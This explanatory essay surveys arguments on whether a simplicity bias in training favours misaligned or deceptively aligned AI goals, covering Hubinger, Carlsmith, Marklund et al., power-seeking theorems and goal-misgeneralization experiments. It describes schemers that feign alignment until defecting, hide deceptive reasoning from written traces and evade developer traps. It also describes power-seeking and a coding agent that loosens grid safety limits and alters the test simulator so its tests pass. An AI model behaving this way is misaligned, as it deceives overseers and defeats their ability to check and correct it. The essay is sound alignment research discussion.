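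Some concepts could take more bits to point at than others if the model kept its concepts in a numbered list with the simplest first. If pleasure were number 15 and wabi-sabi number 125,355, their numbers would take 4 and 17 bits to write. But as Carlsmith points out, this depends on a particular view of how a network stores and looks up concepts, and someone would have to explain why concepts that are easy to store should also be easy to point at.

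His second estimate limits the pointer's length. Suppose a model has 2^50 (about 10^15) concepts that could serve as goals. A 50-bit string is enough to identify each one uniquely. If the model encodes pointers reasonably efficiently and the intended goal has a pointer of average length, that pointer is at most about 50 bits longer than the pointer to the simplest alternative. At one parameter per bit, 50 bits is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

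The number of concepts hardly matters, since doubling it adds only one bit to the pointer. For the 500,000 words in the dictionary, 19 bits would be enough. The assumption that the pointer has average length matters more, because if some concepts have very short pointers, others must have longer ones. The increase can be small. By Kraft's inequality, giving one concept a one-bit pointer leaves half of the codewords for the rest, so their average length rises only from 50 bits to 51. But gradient descent is not guaranteed to produce an efficient code, and Carlsmith says that the details of this kind of argument get tricky.

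### When 50 bits is a lot

Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on why training favours short goals. If the reason is that short goals leave more room for useful computation, 50 parameters out of a trillion are negligible. Carlsmith finds this reason the most compelling, so he can conclude that the advantage is small. But if the reason is that short goals leave more weights free, each extra bit halves the number of weight settings that produce a goal, however large the network is. A 50-bit advantage then makes the shorter goal about 10^15 times as likely. Someone who takes the simplicity prior literally can therefore accept Carlsmith's estimate and still expect training to produce the simpler goal.

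That changes if the training data contain examples on which the goals disagree. Suppose that on each such example, a system with the simpler goal gives the right answer with probability 1 in 1,024, while a system with the intended goal always gives it. Each example then multiplies the odds in favour of the intended goal by 1,024, which is worth 10 bits. Five examples cancel an advantage of 50 bits, whereas cancelling an advantage of a million bits would take 100,000 examples. So if pointers are cheap, human values need far fewer informative examples to overcome a simpler rival. (This is Bayesian arithmetic, which gradient descent may follow only roughly.)

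Training may also make some concepts easier to specify than others. Carlsmith considers whether concepts that matter a lot in training are easier for the model to turn into goals. That would favor the intended goal, since the training objective is built around it, but it would favor reward and approval just as much.

### What a pointer to human values has to settle

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, agree that description length should be measured given a good world model, but they think that human preferences remain long by this measure. They compare these preferences with the goal of predicting the next token, which developers first train language models to do. Almost all the difficulty of prediction lies in modelling the world. Once a system has a world model, the goal "minimise the prediction error" adds very little description length, and they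 think this goal is about as short as the simplest long-term goals.

"Satisfy human preferences" is different, in their view, because it has to specify how to compute preferences from basic facts about the world. Writing the preferences directly into a system's goal would require including all their details. The goal could instead point to human preferences in the system's world model, which would take less information, but specifying where they are might still take many bits.

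Hubinger and colleagues discuss an example of what can go wrong, taken from earlier work by Christiano and colleagues. A system predicts what its cameras will show and chooses the action that it predicts will lead to the most happy people. It could easily choose an action that only makes people look happy on the cameras. A good world model would represent both people's happiness and the camera images, so a pointer could go to either.

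The delivery robot's goal is ambiguous in the same way. "What the customer ordered" could mean what the order database contains, what the customer clicked on, what the customer meant to click on, or what the customer would have ordered after reading the reviews. Choosing among these four readings takes only two bits. Specifying a pointer to human preferences in general would require answering more questions, such as whose preferences count, at what time, how well informed the people are, and what happens when they disagree. If each of these four questions has four possible answers, there are 256 readings, and choosing one takes eight bits. There are surely more than four questions, but there would have to be many more before the length of the pointer became the main problem.

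The more serious difficulty is that many short pointers fit the data. If the database always matches what customers meant, training gives no reason to prefer fetching what they meant to fetching what the database records, even if the two pointers are equally long. To separate the two goals, developers would need examples in which a customer clicked on the wrong thing and the robot was rewarded for bringing the right one, and they would have to notice these cases themselves.

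Prediction has this difficulty too, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge. A predictor needs a concept of its "cameras", meaning the process that turns events in the world into its data. For a language model, this includes what people write on the internet and how developers collect and filter it. In training there is only one data stream, but the goal has to extend to situations with several possible streams, or with nobody collecting data at all. Perhaps the simplest solution is a predictor that considers every process in the world that might be producing its data. Hubinger and colleagues regard this as dangerous, because such a predictor might conclude that its data come from a simulation and let whoever runs the simulation influence its predictions. Ruling this out takes extra bits. Prediction may still be the shorter goal, but its description also has to specify what counts as the truth,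 so its advantage is smaller than the formula for prediction error suggests.

Carlsmith is also puzzled by the claim that prediction error is much simpler than reward within a training episode. The training process computes both, and a model that understands its own training would have a concept of each.

### A stand-in that is almost right

The rival goals discussed so far fit the training data as well as the intended one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that training could favour another goal over human values even if that goal fits the data worse. They imagine developers who describe the intended behaviour in a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications, so precisely that only this behaviour has the lowest possible loss. Such a long specification will probably allow shortcuts, simpler rules that comply with it on most of the training inputs.

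Singular learning theory's trade-off between loss and complexity can be applied to a case where a shortcut is simpler (it has a lower local learning coefficient, λ) and the intended behaviour is more accurate. The trade-off favours the shortcut until there is enough data, so even a perfect specification can produce a simplified version of what the developers meant.

Some invented numbers show how much data "enough" might be. Let the intended behaviour have a λ that is 1,000 higher than the shortcut's. With n examples, each unit of λ costs about log₂ n bits. Let the shortcut lose 10 bits on every example where the two disagree, as in the earlier calculation. The intended behaviour overtakes it when 10 times the number of disagreements exceeds 1,000 · log₂ n:

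| How often they disagree | Total examples needed | Disagreements among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 174,000 | 1,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25 million | 2,450 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.2 billion | 3,160 |

The total grows by a factor of about 18,000 from the first row to the last, but the number of disagreements less than doubles. The developers need a few thousand examples that distinguish the shortcut from the intended goal. If they know what the shortcut is, they can collect such examples on purpose. Otherwise, they have to hope that ordinary data contain enough of them. The table is only a rough guide, because adding examples would also change λ, which depends on the data.

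The difference of 1,000 in λ is the weakest part of the example, because nobody has measured it for human values. If the system represents human values anyway and the goal adds only a 50-bit pointer, the difference at a million examples is about 2.5, and half a dozen disagreements would be enough. The argument about stand-ins therefore depends on the same unknown as the argument about pointers. It is stronger for a system that must learn the distinctions from the specification than for one that has already learned them from other text.

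The argument also relies on gradient descent behaving like Bayesian inference, with more training steps acting like more data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite evidence that it can, from an experiment by Carroll and colleagues (2025) on transformers that had to infer linear rules from examples in their input. These networks first moved towards a general solution with a lower estimated λ, then settled on a memorising solution with a higher one. This order matches the theory, but the simpler solution was the general one, and continued training moved the networks away from it. This suggests that a preference for low complexity can work for or against the solution people want.

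Compressing a model after training may also bring back a preference for shortcuts. To run a model on a phone or a robot, developers often remove some of its weights or store them less precisely, which makes the model smaller but reduces its performance. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect this to make the problem worse, because it makes behaviour that depends on fine distinctions harder to preserve.

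### Power-seeking under a simplicity prior

If a system does learn a simpler goal, the result is not necessarily dangerous. A system that learned "bring red things" would produce a useless bucket of red things. One reason to expect something worse is that more power, in the sense of keeping more options open, helps with many different goals. A theorem connects this idea to description length.

Suppose an agent can take a piece of candy now, which ends the episode, or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. If candy has the highest reward, the agent should take it. Swapping candy's reward with that of either chocolate or the hug gives a new reward function for which waiting is better. Waiting keeps more options open, and for any three different rewards, it is the best choice if either chocolate or the hug gets the highest one, which is two of the three possibilities.

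The theorem covers environments in which one choice leaves the agent with strictly more options than another, or leads to a larger set of final states. In such environments there is a rearrangement of the states that turns every reward function favouring the narrower choice into a different one favouring the wider choice. A short program can find this rearrangement by trying all of them. So if a program of k bits computes a reward function that favours the narrower choice, a program of k + c bits, which first swaps the states and then runs the original program, computes one that favours the wider choice. The constant c is the same for every reward function. Adding up the weights gives

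P(power-seeking) ≥ 2^−c · P(not power-seeking)

where P is the simplicity prior over reward functions. Nobody can therefore hope that dangerous goals are always much more complicated than safe ones. For every safe reward function, there is a power-seeking one that takes at most c more bits.

The bound is weak as a forecast. If c were 15 bits, it would guarantee only that power-seeking reward functions have at least 1/32,768 of the probability of the others. The true ratio is probably much larger, because many rearrangements work and because power-seeking functions also have short programs that don't use a swap. But the theorem can't show that they have most of the probability, since some universal languages give especially short programs to reward functions that don't favour power.

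The researcher who proved the theorem has since rejected much of what he inferred from it. He now thinks it is a mistake to treat a reward function as specifying a goal, because reward changes the network's weights during training, and the resulting system's goal need not be reward or anything the reward function describes. In 2024 he added that he no longer endorsed the post and thought its speculation was wrong, though he still considered its technical explanations correct.

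His first objection is that the theorem concerns agents that act optimally for reward functions drawn from a simplicity prior, and training doesn't obviously produce such agents. The theorem also doesn't separate good goals from bad ones. A robot that brings customers what they ordered has as much reason to avoid being switched off as one that brings red things. Whether a robot's power would be harmful depends on what it would do with that power.

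### Objectives fixed in advance

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study capable agents whose objectives only partly match human preferences. They consider objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the agent brings them about. A designer supplies a proxy objective in advance, and an agent that fully understands its environment then maximises it. They ask how many bits of information about the designer's preferences the proxy must contain to keep the result safe.

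They measure safety against two reference points. The first is the best an agent can do with no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot with random weights falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the outcome when a highly capable agent maximises an objective unrelated to the designer's preferences. It may rearrange the world completely, and the designer will probably hate the result. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below some threshold between the two.

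Under the theorem's conditions, an agent can stay above the threshold only if the proxy contains at least this many bits about the designer's preferences:

I ≥ (1/p) · D(s ‖ u)

Here s is the threshold and u is roughly the value that an unrelated objective would produce (its average plus half a standard deviation). D is a standard measure of how different two probabilities are:

D(s ‖ u) = s · log₂(s/u) + (1 − s) · log₂((1 − s)/(1 − u))

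Finally, p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments the designer thinks possible. If s is 1/2 and u is 2^−20, about one in a million, D is about 9 bits. If p is also at most one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 9 billion bits, or just over a gigabyte.

The factor 1/p is there because naming one good outcome doesn't help if the agent can't reach it, so the designer has to list enough alternatives to include an achievable one. For an agent that writes software for a company, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries. The terabyte figure may be too high for their purpose, because the theorem concerns only the bits needed to identify some safe outcome. If many outcomes are safe, that takes fewer bits than describing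 one in full.

The key assumption is that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. An agent that learned that people dislike one blackout would still have no idea whether they dislike a blackout a minute later. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value, though one group's value still gives no information about another's. The same bound then holds, with p as the chance of reaching some outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping outcomes changes little, because similar outcomes can probably be achieved in the same circumstances.

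This last step seems doubtful for the concepts people use. "The lights stay on and nobody gets hurt" covers a vast number of outcomes, and a competent agent could usually reach one of them. If it could do so half the time, 1/p would be 2 and the bound would fall from 9 billion bits to 18. Because this is only a lower bound, 18 bits may not be enough, but the bound no longer shows that safety is out of reach. Its size therefore depends on how well human values generalise from case to case, and a concept that the system has learned from people would let it generalise in this way.

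The designer also doesn't have to write the bits by hand. Text written by people carries information about what they want, and an objective learned from that text could contain some of it. An objective that points to people's current wishes would also let the agent learn more about those wishes as it acts. Marklund and colleagues recommend something similar. Their theory covers objectives fixed before the agent learns about its environment, and they say an agent that keeps asking questions and receiving feedback should do better.

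Their example of a failure is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its objective rewards few outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer who foresaw this could forbid it, but there are too many such strategies to foresee, and a more capable agent will find more of them.

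An agent of limited ability would find fewer. Another of their theorems shows that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can lead to better results than no information, provided the agent stays close enough to harmless default behaviour. Developers already do something like this when they penalise a language model for moving far from its original version during reinforcement learning, or stop training early.

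A short goal that omits a lot may be good enough for a weak system but disastrous for a strong one, so how closely a learned goal must match human values depends on the system's capability. But the theorems apply to an agent that maximises its objective without limit. Marklund and colleagues note that a trained system with frozen weights doesn't explicitly optimise its training objective, and they leave open whether it might act as if it did.

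### Simplicity as a measure of catastrophe

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a second paper by the same researchers, uses description length to define what counts as a catastrophe. The definition starts with the baseline value, which is how well things go if nobody deploys the agent. A robot that breaks a vase does worse than the baseline, but nobody would call this a catastrophe, so the definition needs a second point to set the scale. The worst possible outcome is unsuitable because a malicious agent would aim for it, while the usual worry is about an agent that is indifferent to people.

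They propose what they call the orthogonal value. Take all the probability distributions over possible histories of the world and pick the one with the shortest program. The orthogonal value is the average value, by human preferences, of a history drawn from it independently of those preferences. Performance V is then catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η · (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) · (baseline value)

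In an example with a 48-by-48 grid, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance is catastrophic to degree 1/2 if it is 3.9 or lower.

The computer game Minecraft, in which players build with blocks in a three-dimensional world, shows why the drop to the orthogonal value would be bad. In a world with a billion cells and 440 types of block, a Python expression of 12 symbols gives every arrangement the same probability. An arrangement drawn this way is noise, so a city that a player had spent years building would be gone. Marklund and colleagues argue that no other expression of 12 symbols or fewer is likely to do better, since it would have to describe buildings and parks. An expression that short is equally unlikely to produce a city the player would find horrifying, such as one made of giant spiders, because that would need a description too.

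The choice of language matters here as it did for the robot's goals. One could design a language in which the player's ideal city had the shortest description, and its orthogonal value would then be excellent. Marklund and colleagues regard such languages as pathological and expect every common programming language to give much the same result. This is more plausible here than for short goals, because a city takes an enormous number of bits to describe in Python. The gap between its description length and that of noise is large enough that most changes of language would not close it.

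They originally defined this second point as the result of a highly capable agent pursuing an unrelated goal. They dropped that definition because it depended on what such an agent would do, which is far from obvious. The new definition leaves out agents, so it sets a scale for harm without predicting that any particular system will cause it.

A system with a short goal need not produce a world with a short description. "Do what the people here would want" is a short goal for a system with a good enough world model, and pursuing it could preserve a city, which takes a long description.

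## Does a simplicity prior favour systems that only pretend to share the training goal?

Most of the rival goals discussed so far had to call for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal, or training would have removed them. A schemer's goal doesn't have to, because the schemer behaves as its developers want until it can safely pursue its own long-term goal. That goal may have a far shorter description than the intended one. In his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argued that a preference for short descriptions therefore favours scheming, which he calls deceptive alignment.

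Deceptive alignment is narrower than dishonesty. For example, a language model may copy a common bug from its training data even though it could write the code correctly. This isn't deceptive alignment, because the model doesn't copy the bug as part of a further plan.

### Three robots with the same score

The argument assumes training so varied that no system can do well without fully understanding what its developers want. For the delivery robot, this would mean warehouses with blue parcels, red buckets, mistaken orders and every other case that could expose a wrong goal. "Bring red things" would fail. Hubinger considers three kinds of system that would still get perfect scores:

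- An internally aligned robot has the developers' goal written into it.
- A corrigibly aligned robot has the goal of finding out what the developers want and doing it.
- A deceptively aligned robot wants something else, such as as many stamps as possible in the long run, and delivers parcels so that it can pursue stamps later.

He illustrates them with an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, in which God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he shares God's values. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible says, and would change his behaviour if he found he had misread it. Blaise Pascal follows it to stay out of hell and would rather be doing mathematics.

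All three robots behave identically in training, so adding more test cases of the same sort can't separate them.

### Adding up the lengths

Hubinger first supposes that training has low path dependence and mostly finds short programs, whatever route it takes. He divides each system's program into three parts:

total length = world model + optimisation procedure + goal

The optimisation procedure searches for ways to achieve the goal. All three robots must understand the same world and plan equally well, so he assumes they share the first two parts and differ only in the goal. The internally aligned robot's goal must spell out the whole training objective. The corrigibly aligned robot needs a pointer that picks out the right thing in every case. The deceptively aligned robot needs only the simplest long-term goal.

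The deceptive robot also has to know what its developers want, but this knowledge is part of the world model, which all three robots need. The robot must then work out that acting on this knowledge will get it more stamps. Hubinger says this reasoning happens in the network's activations, the numbers it computes anew for each input, and so adds nothing to the description of the weights.

Suppose that the world model takes 1,000,000 bits, the optimisation procedure 10,000 bits and the simplest long-term goal 40 bits. The table gives invented lengths for the goal alone, under three training objectives:

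| Kind of robot | Complex objective | Moderate objective | Simple objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | 5,000 | 200 | 30 |
| Corrigibly aligned | 300 | 60 | 35 |
| Deceptively aligned | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The 1,010,000 bits that the robots share cancel out. The simplicity prior makes the deceptive robot 2^260 (about 10^78) times as likely as the corrigible one with the complex objective, and about a million times as likely with the moderate objective. With the simple objective, the internally aligned robot is 1,024 times as likely as the deceptive one. The ranking flips when one of the aligned goals becomes shorter than the simplest long-term goal.

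Predicting the next token may be simple enough for this, so Hubinger worries less about language models trained only to predict text than about systems trained to maximise human approval. In the comments on the talk, he gave a probability of about 90% that reinforcement learning in complex environments would eventually produce deceptive alignment if developers kept scaling it up, and about 70% for language modelling. He asked readers not to take the numbers too seriously.

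He describes the gap between deceptive and non-deceptive systems as the number of bits that developers are "underwater". In the table, this is 260 bits with the complex objective and 20 with the moderate one. He thinks that 10 bits might be easy to make up, while 10,000 might require rebuilding the training process, and he doesn't know which figure is closer to the real gap. Having a model write out its reasoning might make up about two bits. That would make openly deceptive reasoning easy to catch, but a system that keeps the deception out of what it writes is hardly more complex than one that includes it.

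The table uses only the simplest goal of each kind. Hubinger thinks this approximates a simplicity prior well, but it can underestimate the deceptive share. If there were also a million long-term goals of 50 bits each, together they would have about as much weight as one 30-bit goal. With the simple objective, the internally aligned robot would then lose its entire lead.

### The route through training

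Hubinger gives a separate argument for when path dependence is high, which compares how much each change to the system improves its score and doesn't directly use total description length.

Early in training, the system picks up rough proxy goals and some knowledge of the world. Improving either one brings diminishing returns, so training should improve both together. To become internally aligned, the system would have to perfect its proxies before it understood its own training. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely when the objective is complex, partly because most early gains come from understanding the world.

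The system will therefore come to know more about what training rewards than its proxies capture. Training can make it act on this knowledge either by replacing the proxies with a pointer to the training objective, which gives a corrigibly aligned system, or by extending the proxies into long-term goals, which gives a deceptively aligned one.

Hubinger thinks the pointer would need many corrections. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees will usually follow its mother. But if it saw a person first, learning who its mother is won't make it follow her, because its pointer is still to the first thing it saw. Extending the proxies, by contrast, is a single short change, and everything the system then learns about its training immediately improves its score. From then on, the content of its goal doesn't affect the score, so training doesn't push the goal to change.

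Robert Kirk, in a comment on the talk, doubted that this change is so simple, because the system must already be able to plan over long periods and some proxies make sense only within a task. A habit of finishing work before the deadline, for instance, has no obvious long-term version. He also questioned whether the system would ever know much more about the objective than its proxies capture. If it represents the objective in detail mainly because it uses that representation to choose actions, its knowledge of the objective and its proxies should improve together. This seems a good objection for a robot that learns only from rewards, but it is weaker for a language model, which learns about machine learning in order to predict text about it.

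Hubinger wrote in *Sticky goals* (Hubinger, 2022) that it was "quite unclear" whether gradient descent would extend the old goals or replace them. He proposed testing this in Minecraft by training an agent to build diamond houses in one area, then keeping it out of that area and rewarding it only for collecting diamonds. Researchers would then stop the rewards, let the agent back in and see whether it built houses. If it did, the old goal had probably survived, with collecting diamonds as a means to it.

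One commenter offered odds of 10 to 1 against this. A reason given in the discussion was that the agent wouldn't be good enough at reasoning from means to ends. If so, we would learn little about more capable systems from a negative result. Hubinger expects training to favour deception eventually, however strongly goals resist change. As developers train on more complex objectives, a pointer to the objective becomes harder to build, while extending the old proxies stays about as easy.

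### Whether pretending adds to the length

Carlsmith's doubt that only the goal differs applies here. The deceptive robot has to reason about why a high score is useful and when it can safely stop pretending, which may require extra parameters. With the moderate objective, 20 extra bits, or about one or two parameters, would cancel the deceptive robot's lead.

In the discussion of *Sticky goals*, Hubinger answered a similar point by arguing that any system that does well on tasks requiring planning already has a general planner. With a long-term goal, that planner would work out by itself that pretending is useful. This is plausible for an ideal planner, but a real network may have learned to plan only for the kinds of problems it was trained on, and would then need something extra to pretend.

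A commenter in the same discussion raised a different problem, which is that the deceptive robot needs a procedure for working out what the training process rewards in order to get a high score. An aligned robot could contain the same procedure and have the goal "do whatever this procedure outputs". The two programs would then be about equally long, however complex the training objective was.

Hubinger replied that the deceptive robot builds its pointer to the training objective at run time instead of storing it in its weights. A planner that searches for ways to get stamps will discover that a high training score is one of them, so its program doesn't have to refer to training. The aligned robot must value one particular thing in its world model, so its program has to specify which.

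The commenter objected that "do what the training process rewards" is not a very complex goal either, but changed their mind after a conversation with Hubinger. The argument that convinced them applies to a special case in which only simplicity matters, the world model is extremely short (perhaps just the laws of physics), and the system works out everything else at run time. The weights then contain no ready-made concept of a training process that a goal could refer to.

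This answer seems right for the special case, but current networks are very different. They store a huge number of concepts, since they could never work out what a warehouse is from the laws of physics each time they saw one. If a network already has a concept of its training, pointing to it may take only a few dozen bits. Even so, the objection only makes deceptive alignment less likely relative to other results, some of which are also bad. For example, a robot that does whatever training rewards would get the reward without delivering anything if it found a way to.

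### Dividing behaviour into a goal and a planner

The three-part sum also assumes a definite boundary between a system's goal and its planner. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that simplicity isn't enough to locate this boundary from behaviour alone. They were studying how an AI might learn what people want by watching what they do, when people often act against their own interests.

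They define a planner p as any rule, good or bad, that turns a reward function R into a policy π. A pair (p, R) explains a policy if p(R) = π. Without further restrictions, any reward function can explain any policy, because the planner might ignore the reward and produce π regardless. One might expect Occam's razor to exclude such explanations. But consider three pairs that always explain π:

- a planner that ignores its reward function and always produces π, with a reward of 0 for everything;
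- a greedy planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for the action that π takes and 0 for every other action;
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for the action that π takes and 0 for every other action.

Now take any other pair that explains π, including the one that truly describes the person. Running its planner on its reward function gives π, and a short program can turn π into any of the three pairs above. If c is the length of the extra programming, then

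K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(true pair) + c

So these useless explanations are always within c bits of the shortest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that c is small in any reasonable language, because the steps can be written with little more than a loop and a minus sign. They acknowledge that the true pair could be the shortest by far in a contrived language.

The same method works for a goal and its opposite. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of a reward function and then applies p. The pair (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R), because the two minus signs cancel, and the two pairs differ in length by at most c. Under a simplicity prior, a robot that wants to deliver orders and plans well is therefore about as likely as one that wants to avoid delivering them and plans as badly as possible.

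Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would accept is much longer than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify every human bias precisely, including why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People do largely agree about each other's preferences, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity.

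The theorem doesn't refute Hubinger's argument, because it concerns different explanations of one policy, whereas his three robots would behave differently once training ended. One could restate his argument without goals by comparing the shortest whole programs that do well in training and asking what they do afterwards. But the 260-bit gap between two goals would no longer guarantee a 260-bit gap between the programs, because a program with a shorter goal can have a longer planner. The argument needs a separate reason to think all three robots would have the same planner. Researchers might find one by looking inside a network. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since it assumes that only behaviour is visible.

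If goals and skills are mixed together in a network, keeping the planner and swapping the goal might also make the system worse at its task. Carlsmith imagines two equally intelligent people who stack bricks for a million years. One loves stacking bricks, and the other does it to earn money for making paperclips. The one who loves it would probably have many small preferences about bricks that also improve their stacking. Carlsmith calls this argument fairly speculative and notes that people often do very well at work they do only for money.

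### Maximising hydrogen

The simplicity argument also has a strange implication. If training strongly favours short goals and the path it takes doesn't affect which goal results, a deceptive system should end up with the shortest possible long-term goal. Carlsmith gives "maximize hydrogen" as an example of what this might be for a system with a detailed model of physics. Training should then produce systems with this goal even if it rewarded them only for collecting gold coins and never involved hydrogen.

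Carlsmith doubts this, and most accounts of deceptive alignment describe goals more closely linked to training, such as wanting gold things forever. That link would make sense if concepts that matter in training are easier to turn into goals. But, as with human values, that would also make the intended goal shorter to describe.

This creates a difficulty for Hubinger's answer about run-time pointers. The answer works best for a system with a very short, physics-like world model, but that same system should have a goal about something like hydrogen. Anyone who instead expects a goal related to gold is assuming either that the network stores concepts from its training, which makes a pointer to the training objective short to describe, or that the route training takes matters, in which case total length is the wrong thing to compare.

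A strong preference for short goals would also weaken the motive for pretending. Suppose a robot with a 60-bit goal about stamps pretends to be aligned so that training will leave this goal alone. If training keeps shortening goals anyway, it will replace the stamp goal with a 40-bit goal about hydrogen, and the pretence will have failed to protect it. In a discussion that Carlsmith reports, Hubinger replied that the robot might reason about what kind of system it should be, and conclude that it should also get a high score because training might favour systems like it. Carlsmith answers that a robot that can tell its goal isn't the simplest has little reason to believe that training favours systems like it.

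Carlsmith thinks the best version of the simplicity argument compares only how many bits it takes to point to each concept that the system already has. He imagines these concepts in a numbered list. Suppose the intended goal is number 12,634 and reward is number 35,364, so that pointing to them takes 14 and 16 bits. If any of the first 100 concepts would give the system a reason to pretend, pointing to it takes at most 7 bits. A deceptive system's pointer can be shorter because it can point to any concept that gives it such a reason, whereas an aligned system has to point to one particular concept.

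This version applies even if human values and the training objective are simple. But as with the 50-bit pointer, a saving of 7 bits matters only if one takes the simplicity prior literally, in which case it makes deception 128 times as likely. If the intended goal were among the first few concepts on the list, there would be no advantage. Carlsmith concludes that deceptive systems can probably have simpler goals than the alternatives, but that the difference may be very small.

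### The cost of extra thinking

Hubinger accepts that deceptive systems are at a disadvantage because they have to compute more. An internally aligned robot can start planning its delivery at once, but a deceptive one must first work out that making the delivery will help it get stamps. If training also favours fast programs, this extra step counts against deception.

Carlsmith describes other reasoning that a pretending system has to do. It has to keep checking whether the time has come to stop pretending, and avoid traps its developers set to test it. He thinks this could be much harder than deciding to pretend, and compares it to choosing the right moment for a coup in a police state that regularly stages fake opportunities. A system that also sabotages its developers' work in the meantime has even more to think about. A saboteur in the Manhattan Project, unlike a spy, could not behave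 exactly like a loyal employee.

Carlsmith also roughly compares the loss of speed from pretending with the gain in simplicity. He supposes that a network can perform about 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and that deciding to pretend takes at least ten of them, or about 0.1% of its computing time. By his earlier estimate, leaving out a concept such as honesty would save at most 0.0001% of the network's parameters. He therefore thinks the loss probably outweighs the gain, though he suspects both are too small to matter next to factors such as when developers stop training.

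The comparison treats 1% of the computing time as equal in value to 1% of the parameters, which may be wrong. A network might also do the extra reasoning in parallel with its other work, or store the conclusion that it should do well in training instead of deriving it each time. As Carlsmith notes, storing the conclusion would take up room, and training might then keep the conclusion and discard the goal that led to it.

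A post on an alignment forum makes the trade-off between speed and simplicity more explicit. In simplified form, each program has a cost:

cost = description length + b × (steps per input)

Let b be the number of extra bits of description length that saving one step of computation offsets in training. An honest system stores a description of the training objective. One kind of deceptive system stores only a simple goal and works out the training objective again for every input. Another stores the simple goal, the description of the training objective, and a check for whether training is over. This second deceptive system is longer and slower than the honest one, so training favours the honest one over it for any value of b.

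The deceptive system that stores only a simple goal can still win, because with the complex objective in the table it needs 260 fewer bits than the corrigibly aligned robot. If it takes 1,000 extra steps per input, it wins only when b is below 0.26, but if it takes ten, b can be anything below 26. The post argues that for most reasonable values of b, storing a useful fact carries a smaller penalty than deriving it again every time. Developers also have a reason to prefer fast networks, because with a fixed computing budget they can train a faster network on more examples. The argument covers only systems that pretend to share the training goal because training favours short programs. It doesn't rule out a system that became deceptive by a particular route through training, or one that learns to fool its developers' cameras because fooling them earns reward.

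Hubinger doubts that a preference for speed will help much, because he thinks it makes systems generalise badly. His evidence is a pattern called double descent. As researchers make a network larger, its error on new data first falls, then rises to a peak, then falls again. In the translation experiment he cites, the peak comes at about the size where the network first fits its training data almost perfectly. He thinks a speed prior would choose the smallest network that fits the data, and that network does worst on new data. He infers that real-world data have short descriptions rather than fast ones, and that developers will keep building larger networks, moving further from those a speed prior favours.

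This evidence is weaker than it looks. A smaller network has fewer parameters as well as less computation, so choosing the smallest one that fits could equally be described as preferring simplicity, and the result can't show that speed in particular is responsible. Carlsmith also reports an objection from the researcher Rohin Shah that current models don't fit all their training data, so they aren't in the situation the experiment describes. Finally, the forum post recommends the strongest preference for speed that still allows good performance, rather than the fastest possible program, and nobody has measured whether this would be strong enough to prevent deception.

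Hubinger is more hopeful about a penalty on the average time per input than about a limit on the maximum. A system under this penalty would save time by skipping the deceptive reasoning wherever an input has a quick, direct solution. He expects the penalty to discourage deception less on inputs that need long, complex reasoning anyway, where deception might still be the easiest way to a good score.

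## Which goal do game-playing agents learn when training leaves two open?

The three robots in the argument about scheming behave identically throughout training, so we can't tell from their scores which goal each one has. With simpler agents, researchers can find out by training an agent in a game where two goals earn the same reward, then changing the game so that the goals require different actions. If the agent still plays well but pursues the wrong goal, the failure is called goal misgeneralization.

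### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations. One used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. After training the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

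An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway. To see how often, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a crude program that only moved right and sometimes jumped got it in 55.50%. They think the trained agent did slightly better because it was better at staying alive. Shah, Varma and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022) found that their agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible as when it was visible.

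It is less clear which goal the agent learned instead. Its network had two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward and helps train the actor. The critic gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. But when Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through that wall, the actor kept going right all 114 times. The same training apparently produced two different proxy goals, "move right" in the actor and "be at the wall" in the critic.

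In another game, a mouse searched a maze for cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. In a third game, the agent collected keys and used each one to open a chest, and only opening chests earned reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which were displayed in a corner of the screen.

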